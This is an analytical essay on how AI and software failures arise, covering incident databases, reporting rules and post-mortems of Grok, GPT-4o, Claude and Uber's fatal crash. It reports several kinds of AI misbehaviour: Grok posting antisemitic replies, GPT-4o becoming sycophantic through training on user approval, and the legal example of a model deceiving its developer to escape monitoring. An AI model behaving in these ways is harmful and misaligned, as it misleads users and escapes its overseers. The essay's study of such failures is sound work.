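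The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a similar monitor, which also finds incidents in the news. Its definition of an incident requires actual harm, whereas the AI Incident Database also accepts near misses. An error that a safeguard caught in time could therefore appear in the AI Incident Database but not in the OECD's monitor.

### Why press reports seldom show causes

Richards and colleagues accept several earlier researchers' criticism that press reports rarely contain enough technical detail for developers to avoid repeating a mistake. A journalist can often find out what a system did and whom it hurt, but the company holds the code, the training data and the test results. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, add that companies often treat reliability data as proprietary. Official responses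 could supply the missing detail, and the database's editors have tagged them since 2023. But only 5.8 per cent of new incidents have one, and some responses do little more than acknowledge the event.

A full public investigation can produce a much longer list. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona, the first death of its kind. Because this was a transport accident, government investigators published detailed reports. As Richards and colleagues recount, Macrae used these and other public accounts to identify 24 sources of risk, including technical, organisational and cultural ones. The crash may not have required all 24. But a reader with only the first day's news would probably have missed most of them, and most AI incidents are documented only in the news.

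Latent conditions are especially hard to see from outside. Gao and colleagues also surveyed 86 people who build software with AI models. Of these, 97 per cent rated problems in fine-tuning data, which developers use to adapt a model to a task, as very or extremely important, and 96 per cent said the same of problems in pre-training data, which the model learned from originally. Yet Gao and colleagues linked only 7.6 per cent of the incidents to fine-tuning data and 0.5 per cent to pre-training data. They attribute the low figures to the database's dependence on what users can see. A user may notice a biased answer but be unable to tell whether biased data, a poor instruction or a missing filter produced it.

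Public records also leave out most errors that caused no harm. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for recording near misses with AI, although other high-risk industries routinely record theirs. If a pharmacy's filter stops a wrong dose, no journalist writes about it. Published incidents therefore come disproportionately from systems whose safeguards were missing or failed, and an investigator can list the safeguard alongside the original error. This makes combinations of faults look more common than they are among errors in general. Reporters who stop at the most obvious mistake bias the record in the opposite direction, and there is no reason to think the two biases cancel out.

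Accumulation is even harder to find in a list of events. Zheng and colleagues describe degradation data, such as repeated measurements of tyre wear, which are common in traditional reliability engineering but have not yet appeared in AI reliability research. An engineer can turn these measurements into a list of failures by choosing a wear threshold, but the list no longer shows how each tyre reached that threshold. Similarly, if a chatbot becomes slightly more flattering with each release, a database might record the problem only once, on the day somebody complained, and the latest release would appear to be the only cause.

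### What reporting rules ask about causes

Companies know far more about their systems than journalists do, so mandatory reports could supply much of the missing information. One of the two reporting duties in the EU's AI Act, Article 73, requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The duty begins when a provider establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one.

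Sidhu and colleagues list reporting deadlines of 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other cases. A provider this short of time may settle for the first plausible cause, although Article 73 allows an incomplete first report and a fuller one later. Before informing the authorities, providers also may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Engineers who want to remove changes one at a time should therefore do so on a copy.

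This duty probably has little practical effect yet. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) notice, which introduced draft guidance and a reporting template, gave August 2026 as the starting date, but lawmakers then amended the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws.

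The other duty, in Article 55, is in force. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Commission has published a template for these reports too. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported in November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

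A voluntary Code of Practice explains how companies can meet this duty. It asks them for the chain of events that led to the incident and for a root cause analysis, which should cover the model outputs that led to the harm, the factors that contributed to those outputs, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. Although "root cause" is singular, a company can report a conjunction of faults as easily as a single fault. The phrase "chain of events" fits a cascade best, and a company could describe the chain without saying which events were necessary.

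The OECD, which intends its reporting framework as a global benchmark, defines an incident to include harm to which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads. The EU's definition uses the same words. This breadth is sensible for reporting, because an AI system can contribute to harm without directly causing it, but direct and indirect causes need to be counted separately. A total that combined crashes in which software steered the car into a wall with crashes in which software distracted the driver would not show how often the AI's error was enough on its own.

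California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires less information about causes. Developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report needs only basic facts, including the date, the reason the event qualifies and a short, plain description. The law covers some events that have not yet harmed anyone, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York's law, as amended in 2026, uses the same definition of an incident.

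### Outages in production systems

Engineers who run a system can examine causes that reporters never see. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) covers 150 incidents from systems with at least two interacting AI components, such as a search tool that finds documents and a language model that writes answers from them. Of these, 97 came from public post-mortems and issue trackers for 12 open-source projects. The other 53 came from anonymised company reports, which outsiders cannot check.

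Paul and Nandy found silent degradation, in which the system kept producing wrong outputs while passing every health check, in 51 per cent of the incidents. These failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. In 34 per cent of incidents, a failure in one component grew as it passed through others. In eight of the ten incidents that involved timeouts, a single slow tool cut the system's throughput by 60 to 80 per cent within minutes.

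An experiment by Paul and Nandy supports the idea that one fault can be enough to cause a failure. They built a test system with six components and designed 23 scenarios, each with one fault, which they ran 100 times. On average, a failure reached 3.8 components. When they added circuit breakers, which cut off a component after repeated errors, the average fell to 0.4. But because each scenario contained only one fault, the experiment could not reveal failures that require two.

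The rules for selecting and classifying the 150 real incidents also favoured single causes. Paul and Nandy included only incidents with a documented root cause analysis, which excluded unexplained outages, and gave each incident one category based on where the failure began. They also left organisational problems, such as too few staff on call, out of their classification, although Reason found many of his latent conditions in organisational decisions.

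Some of Paul and Nandy's examples involve more than one necessary factor. At one company, a scheduled job rebuilt a document index with a new embedding model, which converts text into numbers so that software can compare passages, but the component that converted users' questions still used the old model. For nine days, the search tool returned irrelevant documents and the language model wrote fluent answers from them. Each embedding model worked on its own, so an engineer could call this an interaction between two sound components, or a single fault in the scheduled job. Paul and Nandy classify it as a retrieval failure.

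In another incident, a tool returned malformed data and the system kept retrying, which cost $2,400 over a weekend. The retry code did not wait longer after each attempt, and this error was missing from its list of errors that should not trigger a retry. Either adding the error to the list or correcting the tool's output would have prevented the loop, while longer waits would only have reduced the bill. The incident counts as one orchestration failure.

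The figures for overlapping patterns also seem inconsistent. Paul and Nandy found outputs with a valid format but a wrong meaning in 22 per cent of incidents, and they say that health checks cannot detect such errors. By their definition, those incidents should also count as silent degradation, so at least 22 per cent of incidents should show two patterns, but they report only 11 per cent. The coders presumably applied the labels more narrowly than the definitions suggest. The 34 per cent figure for cascades is a useful first estimate, but it comes from one short paper, and the analysis needs repeating on records that other researchers can inspect.

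Other outage studies mainly identify where a failure began. Paul and Nandy cite an analysis of 156 severe incidents in AI services, 60 per cent of which came from the inference engine, the software that runs a trained model. They also cite a study of 705 failures reported by users of three model families, in which 45.7 per cent came from the surrounding environment and infrastructure. Engineers can use these percentages to decide where to look first, but not to tell how many things had to go wrong in each failure.

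In a Microsoft study of incidents in the company's generative AI cloud services, Sidhu and colleagues report that people rather than automated monitors raised the alarm in 38.3 per cent of cases. Each of those incidents involved a gap in monitoring as well as the fault that started it. The gap may not have caused the first wrong answer, but it could have contributed to later ones by letting the failure continue.

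Google's earlier studies show how a study's method affects what it finds. In *How ML Breaks* (2020), Papasian and Underwood reviewed a decade of outages in one large machine-learning pipeline. Most had little to do with machine learning and more to do with coordinating work across many computers. A year later, Sambasivan and colleagues published a paper on "data cascades", in which an early problem with data causes growing trouble downstream. Of the 53 AI practitioners they interviewed in India, Africa and the United States, 92 per cent had experienced at least one cascade, and 45 per cent two or more in one project. The outage study counted events that had disrupted a service, while the interviews captured slow damage that might never have triggered an alarm. Neither study shows what share of all failures are cascades.

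### Ordinary software and industrial robots

Researchers who study ordinary software can often read the code and reproduce a failure, so they come closer to counting what it required. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), Yuan and colleagues examined 198 failures in five widely used systems that store or process data across many machines. They found that 77 per cent of the failures needed more than one input event, such as a machine restarting while a user was writing a file, but 90 per cent needed no more than three.

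Forty-eight of the failures were classed as catastrophic because they affected all or most users. In 92 per cent of these, the software detected a non-fatal error and then handled it incorrectly. Both the first error and the bad handling were necessary, which fits the many-causes view. Yet correcting the handling code would have prevented the catastrophe, and this code was often easy to check. In about a third of the catastrophic failures the mistake was trivial, such as error-handling code left empty or containing only a reminder to finish it.

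In related work for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted how many conditions must hold at once before a software fault causes a failure. For example, a crash that happens only when the printer is off and the document is empty takes two conditions. No failure in the study needed more than six. In medical devices, one condition was enough for 66 per cent of failures, and one or two were enough for 97 per cent. The corresponding figures were 68 and 93 per cent for a NASA database, 42 and 70 per cent for a web server, and 29 and 76 per cent for a web browser.

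Most failures need one or two conditions, and progressively fewer need three or more, a pattern known as the interaction rule. These conditions trigger a fault but are not faults themselves, so a faulty line of code that causes a failure only under three conditions is still one fault. A programmer can prevent the failure by correcting that line, although the failure also would not have happened if any of the three conditions had been absent.

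The differences between systems partly fit Reason's inference that more things must go wrong before a better-defended system fails. NASA's engineers found their failures during development, before testing had removed the easy ones. The browser and server failures came from released software and usually needed more conditions. But the medical devices were also released products, and two-thirds of their failures needed only one condition. It is also unclear how well the rule applies to language models. They accept free text instead of a fixed list of settings and may answer the same question differently twice, so testers cannot easily count the conditions a failure needed.

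Du and Chen compiled 42 entries on workplace robot accidents from public sources to make their tests of causal attribution more realistic. They classified 11 as command errors, 11 as missing safeguards (such as a lock that nobody applied), 7 as unexpected starts during maintenance, 6 as pre-empted commands or defeated protections, 6 as mixed failures, and 1 as an error passed along a chain of commands. In every entry with several failures, the accident required all of them. No entry resembled the case of the two clean-up jobs, either of which would have been enough to delete the customer's files.

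The entries include reports on individual cases, a published analysis of 41 deaths, and existing lists of accident types, so they are not a random sample of accidents. The share of conjunctions depends on how one reads the categories. Only the 6 mixed failures, or 14 per cent, are conjunctions by label. But a missing lock injures a worker only if the robot also moves, and an unexpected start is dangerous only if nobody has cut the power. Counting these two groups as conjunctions would bring the total to 24 of 42, or 57 per cent.

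### How coding rules change the count

The studies differ so much in what they count that their results cannot be averaged.

| Records | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pittaras and McGregor: 41 AI incidents | Technical failures that probably or almost certainly contributed | 3.78 per incident on average |
| Gao and colleagues: 874 AI incidents | Types of failure | Between 14% and 54% had more than one |
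| Paul and Nandy: 150 AI outages | The place where the failure began | One each, by rule |
| Du and Chen: 42 robot-accident entries | The causal pattern | 14% mixed failures, or 57% on a broader reading |
| Yuan and colleagues: 198 software failures | Input events needed | 77% needed more than one |
| Kuhn and colleagues: four kinds of software | Conditions needed | 32% to 71% needed more than one |

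The software studies give the best evidence on how many causes a failure has, because they examined what each failure needed to occur. They support only a modest version of the many-causes view. Many failures needed more than one event or condition, but the usual number was two or three, far below the 75 causes and contributing factors on Card's diagram of a hospital error. For AI systems, Paul and Nandy's experiment shows that one fault can spread through most of a system that lacks barriers. None of the AI studies shows how often several errors were necessary, because none applied the but-for test to a representative set of incidents.

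The count for the pharmacy's wrong doses depends heavily on each study's rules. Paul and Nandy would record one failure, which began where the assistant looked up the dose. Gao and colleagues might choose two categories, an unreliable system and poor data management. Annotators using the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy could also record the narrow tests and the disabled filter. Kuhn and colleagues would find one condition, a question about the syrup, if they varied only the customers' questions, and two if they also varied the filter's setting.

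Du and Chen found the same effect when they tested groups of language models on arithmetic problems. One model in each group was assigned to combine the others' answers correctly. Du and Chen expected very few of the failures with a single planted fault to have joint causes, but 138 of 145 did when they counted that model's errors in combining answers as causes. The usual practice of naming one culprit would have assigned a single cause to each of the same failures.

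## Post-mortems of deployed systems: one change or several

A company that runs an AI system can test explanations that outsiders can only guess at, because it has the logs and both the old and new versions. In 2025 and 2026, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic explained four failures of their chatbots and coding tools in enough detail for outsiders to compare them with the six patterns. The US government's investigators, who had no product to defend, gave a fuller explanation in their report on Uber's fatal 2018 test-car crash.

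### Grok and the retired instructions

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People on the social network X can get a public reply from it by typing its name in a post. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

In *Update on where has @grok been & what happened on July 8th* (2025), xAI traced Grok's bad replies on X to one change. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code upstream of the chatbot unexpectedly added eleven retired instructions. Staff noticed the replies the next morning and switched Grok off on X at about 3:13 p.m., some 16 hours after the update.

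Engineers then used ablation to find which of the eleven instructions mattered, and named three: to tell it like it is and not fear offending people who are politically correct; to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering; and to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to reinforce whatever a thread already contained, including hate speech. xAI deleted all eleven instructions, then simulated the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies to confirm the problem was gone.

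Of the recent post-mortems, this is the best case for a single fault. The failure began within hours of the update, and if the simulated threads produced no bad output, it would not have happened without the retired instructions. That doesn't show that the instructions were enough to cause it on their own. A better test of that would be to add the eleven instructions to an earlier, sound version of Grok. xAI mentioned "multiple ablations and experiments" but published no results from them.

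The most likely second factor is a change xAI had made a few days earlier. PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, reports that over the weekend of 4 July xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. These instructions pushed in the same direction as the retired ones, so the update may have done harm only because they were already there. They were apparently not enough by themselves, since the worst replies came only after the update. xAI also gave a newer model, Grok 4, a similar instruction soon afterwards, though limited to well-substantiated claims, according to MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated*. But the weekend's instructions could still have contributed, as the pharmacy's disabled filter did despite being harmless by itself. To find out whether they were necessary, xAI would have to replay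 the threads of 8 July with the retired instructions but without the weekend ones.

It is also unclear whether any of the three harmful lines was enough alone or whether it took two or three together. To find out, xAI would need results for all eight combinations of the lines being present or absent. Different lines may also have produced different replies. Musk said at the time that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which fits the line about matching a post's tone. However, Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some replies contained Nazi references that no user had prompted, and matching a post's tone cannot easily explain those.

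Before a release, xAI normally tests the language model alone, then connects it to Grok and tests the whole system, including its instructions, against the kinds of people who use X. xAI did not say whether the update of 7 July went through any of these tests. If engineers skipped them because they treated the update as a routine code change, and the tests would have caught the behaviour, skipping them may be a second but-for cause. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, a group of US lawmakers (Rosen, Lankford and colleagues, 2025) asked about an earlier update, released on 4 July. They asked whether xAI had followed its usual process and whether tests before that update had shown any sign of antisemitism.

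The failure therefore fits the single-fault pattern if the whole update counts as one change, but it may be a conjunction if each instruction counts separately. xAI also stressed that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. Since the model had not changed, the update reasonably explains why Grok failed on that Tuesday and not a week earlier, but it does little to explain why a few lines about tone and candour were enough to make a chatbot praise Hitler, when another model might have ignored them.

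Even after xAI deleted the instructions, the first failure helped to cause another, as in a cascade. According to a later explanation from xAI, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the new Grok 4 model had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme.

### GPT-4o and the weakened reward signal

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's instructions, which reduced much of the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

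OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy within a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave one main cause, the company's excessive focus on short-term user feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described several changes that had each looked beneficial but might have made the model sycophantic when combined.

The second explanation depends on how OpenAI trains its models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers choose how much weight each signal gets. The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened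 its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and training compares two replies. The honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval, while the flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. When the primary signal has 80 per cent of the weight and user approval has the rest, the honest reply scores higher overall, at 0.72 to 0.66. One change then moves five percentage points of weight to user approval, and the honest reply still leads, at 0.70 to 0.675. After a second change of the same size, the flattering reply leads by 0.69 to 0.68, and training starts to favour flattery. The two changes have this effect by accumulating, since a single shift of ten points would have done the same.

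OpenAI has not shown that the changes combined to cause the sycophancy. It called its explanation an "early assessment", wrote that each change "may have played a part", and published no ablation. The rollback removed every change at once, so it shows only that the cause was somewhere in the release. The evidence also varies by change. OpenAI explained that thumbs-up ratings could encourage flattery because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies. It reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not explain how the fresher data would contribute.

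The new reward signal alone could therefore have caused the flattery. To rule this out, OpenAI would have to train one version with only that signal added and another with every change except that signal, then measure how much each one flatters users. This takes far more work than deleting a line from Grok's instructions.

That each change had looked beneficial individually is also weak evidence that each was harmless alone. OpenAI tests such adjustments separately before combining them, but none of its deployment tests measured sycophancy. A change that made the model more flattering by itself could have passed, and might even have scored well with people who enjoyed the flattery.

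The update went through several checks before release. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, did not explicitly report sycophancy, but some thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the offline evaluations and A/B tests than to these testers' concerns, and released the update.

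One of these checks had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI's A/B tests look at measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward signal trained the model on the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would also do well in a test of approval. The fault and the failure to catch it could therefore share one cause, the mistaken assumption that users' approval shows a reply is good.

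Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the tests over the expert testers. Holding the release back would certainly have prevented the harm. But OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o, and it did not say how often testers had felt uneasy about a version that turned out well. If they often did, vague unease would have been a poor reason to stop. The lack of a sycophancy test was easier to notice in advance. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers at the company were studying related problems. Someone who compared the rules with the list of tests could have found the gap without foreseeing how the training changes would combine.

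### Three bugs behind one set of complaints

From August to early September 2025, many users complained that Claude models were getting worse. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the complaints to three infrastructure bugs that arose separately.

The first bug began on 5 August, when the routing system sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Anthropic had configured these servers for an upcoming version that could read much longer texts. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, and two days later the share of misrouted requests peaked at 16 per cent. The system also tended to keep sending a user's follow-up messages to the same wrong server. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

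The traffic change was a but-for cause of the failure's peak size, but not of the failure itself. Without the change, about 0.8 per cent of requests would still have gone to the wrong place, and the peak was 20 times larger. The change would have been harmless if the routing had worked.

The second bug was a misconfiguration introduced on 25 August on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that should rarely appear, so an answer in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

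The third bug clearly required two causes together. When Claude writes, it calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and chooses among the most likely. Anthropic used a faster, approximate method to find these candidates, but a hidden compiler bug sometimes made the method return completely wrong results. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a related problem and unknowingly masked the compiler bug too. They removed the workaround in late August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The compiler bug had done little visible harm while the workaround was in place, and removing the workaround would have been safe if the compiler had worked correctly. The compiler bug was therefore a latent condition, and removing the workaround was the trigger.

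The three bugs were separate faults that overlapped in time. They had different symptoms, affected different sets of models and needed different repairs. Correcting the routing, for example, would not have removed the Thai characters. All three were active at once for about a week, and Sonnet 4 was exposed to at least two of them and probably all three. People who compared their experiences online therefore gave contradictory descriptions of what seemed to be one decline.

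Anthropic's count of the problems grew as its engineers learned more. On 9 September, the company announced in *Model output quality* (2025), a running notice on its status page, that it had found two separate issues. By 17 September it was describing three. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others. Anthropic confirmed that the compiler bug had affected one model, Claude Haiku 3.5, but it could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there only as a precaution. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of Sonnet 4's decline came from each bug.

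The three bugs were independent, but they went unnoticed for shared reasons. Anthropic's evaluations were not sensitive enough to detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen problems. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* emphasises that the company took too long to notice the problems. Better evaluations might have shortened all three failures. InfoQ (2025), a software news site, reports that outside engineers pointed to another shared condition, the difficulty of running one service on three kinds of hardware. That difficulty may explain why such bugs are likely, but not why these three arrived in the same month.

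### Claude Code and the changes that did not compound

Users complained about Claude Code again in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again names three changes. This time the dates alone show that the changes had limited opportunity to make one another worse.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting, which controls how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. At the high setting, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but was much faster. Users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April. The software had not malfunctioned. Anthropic had knowingly given up some quality for speed, which it later called the wrong trade-off.

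The second change, on 26 March, did contain a bug. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning during a session so that it can refer back to why it made each edit. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away, so that resuming the session would take less processing, but the bug made the program clear it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less of its earlier reasoning, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Anthropic believes that the bug also made people reach their usage limits faster, because the program could no longer reuse stored text. If so, one bug caused two complaints that looked unrelated. Engineers fixed the bug on 10 April.

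On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 words in most final replies. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both models they tested, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

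The three changes mostly caused separate problems, and for most of the period users with different complaints were describing different faults. The length limit took effect six days after engineers had fixed the caching bug and nine days after they had restored the effort setting, so it never operated alongside either. The other two changes coincided for only 12 days, from 26 March to 7 April. During that time, someone who returned to an old session at the default setting could have had a model that did less reasoning and also lost its earlier reasoning. The two changes might have made each other's effects worse for that person, but Anthropic published no measurement of this.

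The length limit's effect may involve a smaller interaction. Anthropic wrote that the limit hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", but did not name the other changes. Removing one line shows that the line made a difference, given the rest of the instructions. To find the lines it interacted with, engineers would have to remove lines in pairs. The 3 per cent figure comes from only one of several evaluations, and engineers who run many evaluations will sometimes see a drop by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the drop appeared in two models.

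The caching bug passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and trials by Anthropic's own staff. These checks probably all missed it because it appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments then made it harder to find. One was an internal test of how the servers queued messages. The other changed how the program displayed Claude's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Neither experiment caused the failure or harmed users, but together they kept engineers from seeing the bug on their own machines, and the search took more than a week. Anthropic later gave the faulty code to two of its models for review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see enough of the surrounding code, and Opus 4.6 did not.

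Outside evidence confirms that quality fell but does little to separate the causes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, which found that Claude had begun to edit code sooner, research it less before editing, and reason less deeply. Either lower effort or lost reasoning could have caused these changes. InfoQ also mentions a user who found the length instructions still in place after Anthropic had announced their removal, and who got better results with a script that counteracted them. InfoQ takes this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the script targeted five different failings at once, so its success cannot show which one mattered.

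Users also raised a possible cause that Anthropic's post-mortem left out. Claude Code sometimes passes tasks to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, and some users found it did this more often than they expected. If that lowered the quality of their results, the three faults do not explain every complaint.

All three changes were meant to save time or computing by making the model think less, resend less text or write less. Some users suspected that cost was the real motive for clearing old reasoning, and Anthropic told *Fortune* that computing power was scarce across the industry. An investigator like Reason might treat the pressure to economise as a latent condition behind all three changes. That is a reasonable hypothesis about why they were made, but it would not have helped an engineer find out why Claude kept forgetting things.

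### Uber's fatal test drive

The oldest and best-documented of the five failures happened in Tempe, Arizona, at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, when a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

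The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. It then switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" before settling for a time on "bicycle". Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. Uber also had not designed it to expect pedestrians away from a crosswalk. This part of the accident was a cascade, in which wrong labels led to lost records and then to wrong predictions.

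The software detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard, in case the alarm was false. After that second, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision, not merely soften one. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact and hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The operator was streaming a television show on a phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes and looked up for the last time about one second before the crash. The NTSB determined that the "probable cause" was her failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It listed five contributing factors. Three were Uber's poor assessment of risks, its weak supervision of operators, and its failure to deal with the way people stop paying attention to automation that usually works. The others were Herzberg's decision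 to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of such tests.

The NTSB had unusually good evidence about what would have prevented the crash:

| Correction | Evidence | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| An attentive operator | Braking tests and sight lines at the scene | 2 to 4 seconds in which to react and avoid the crash |
| Volvo's own emergency braking left on | Volvo's simulation of 20 variations in how Herzberg walked | No collision in 17, and an impact below 10 miles per hour in the other 3 |
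| Uber's software from September 2018 | Uber's simulation | Braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact, and no collision |

The two simulations came from companies with an interest in the result, and Volvo's assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, re-staged the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. It found that a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal before hitting it.

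Uber had switched off Volvo's braking system during automated driving because the two systems' radars might interfere and because the car had no way to prioritize conflicting braking commands. After the crash, engineers at the two companies solved both problems. Uber had also removed the second operator from its cars about five months before the crash. A second operator might have seen Herzberg or told the driver to put the phone away, though this can't be tested.

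The crash therefore came from several failures together. Correcting any one of at least three factors would probably have saved Herzberg's life, and the operator's distraction was only one of them. Switching off Volvo's brakes did not make the operator look at the phone, so a chain is a poor image for these factors. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) nevertheless quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, as calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber. The factors inside the company may have had a common cause, since the NTSB attributed all three of its contributing factors about Uber to an inadequate safety culture.

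The board approved the probable cause by three votes to none, but its decision to single out the operator has critics. Visual Expert, a website on human factors in accidents, calls the decision highly surprising because the NTSB accepted that people are very poor at watching for failures in automated systems. If long periods of successful automation make operators inattentive, the distraction was partly a result of Uber's design. This defence is limited because the operator knew that Uber banned phones and chose to watch a show. Still, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, even though it rarely checked the videos. A reviewer could have learned from those cases that the last safeguard was unreliable.

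Uber's cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times before the crash, and this operator had completed it 73 times in automated mode. The software's weaknesses and the disabled brakes had not killed anyone there before. Perrow thought investigators usually neglected comparisons with trips like these. The earlier trips suggest that the design faults were not enough to kill someone without a pedestrian in the wrong place and an operator looking away. The comparison is imperfect because Uber's software kept changing and many of the earlier trips had two people in the car.

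### Which failures companies explain

The accounts differ as much in their evidence as in the number of causes they name.

| Failure | Stated cause | Evidence | Best-fitting pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, July 2025 | One update that restored old instructions | Ablations and replayed threads, with no results published | Single fault, or a conjunction if each instruction counts separately |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Several training changes | A full rollback, with no ablation published | Accumulation, if OpenAI's early assessment is right |
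| Claude, August–September 2025 | Three infrastructure bugs | Different symptoms, dates and repairs | Overlap, with a conjunction inside the third bug |
| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Three product changes | Dates, a confirmed bug, and a 3% drop on one evaluation | Mostly overlap |
| Uber, March 2018 | One probable cause and five contributing factors | Vehicle data, simulations and road tests | Conjunction |

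These failures are not a random sample. Uber could not have hidden a death on a public road, but the other companies chose what to explain and how much to publish. They wrote about failures that the public had already noticed. Grok's replies were visible to anyone on X, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and Claude's users had been complaining for weeks. The companies would probably not have published a post-mortem of a fault that engineers fixed before anyone complained, or of one that they never managed to explain.

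This selection may favour failures with several causes. In its post-mortem of September 2025, which Willison quotes, Anthropic wrote that it doesn't usually share so much technical detail, but that "the scope and complexity of these issues" justified it. By that standard, a simple bug with a simple fix would get only a brief mention in the release notes. Anthropic also supplied two of the five accounts, and both describe overlaps, so the table may reflect that company's willingness to publish more than how often overlaps occur.

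Concern for reputation can push a company the other way, toward blaming a discrete bug. A retired block of code is easier to admit to than a flaw in how the company trains its models, and xAI emphasised that its model was not at fault. Some users suspected Anthropic of quietly weakening Claude to save money, and in both of its accounts, the company denied ever reducing quality on purpose. A discrete bug was a convenient answer to that charge and, on the evidence, a correct one. OpenAI, by contrast, replaced a short explanation with a longer, less flattering one, in which it admitted overruling its own testers.

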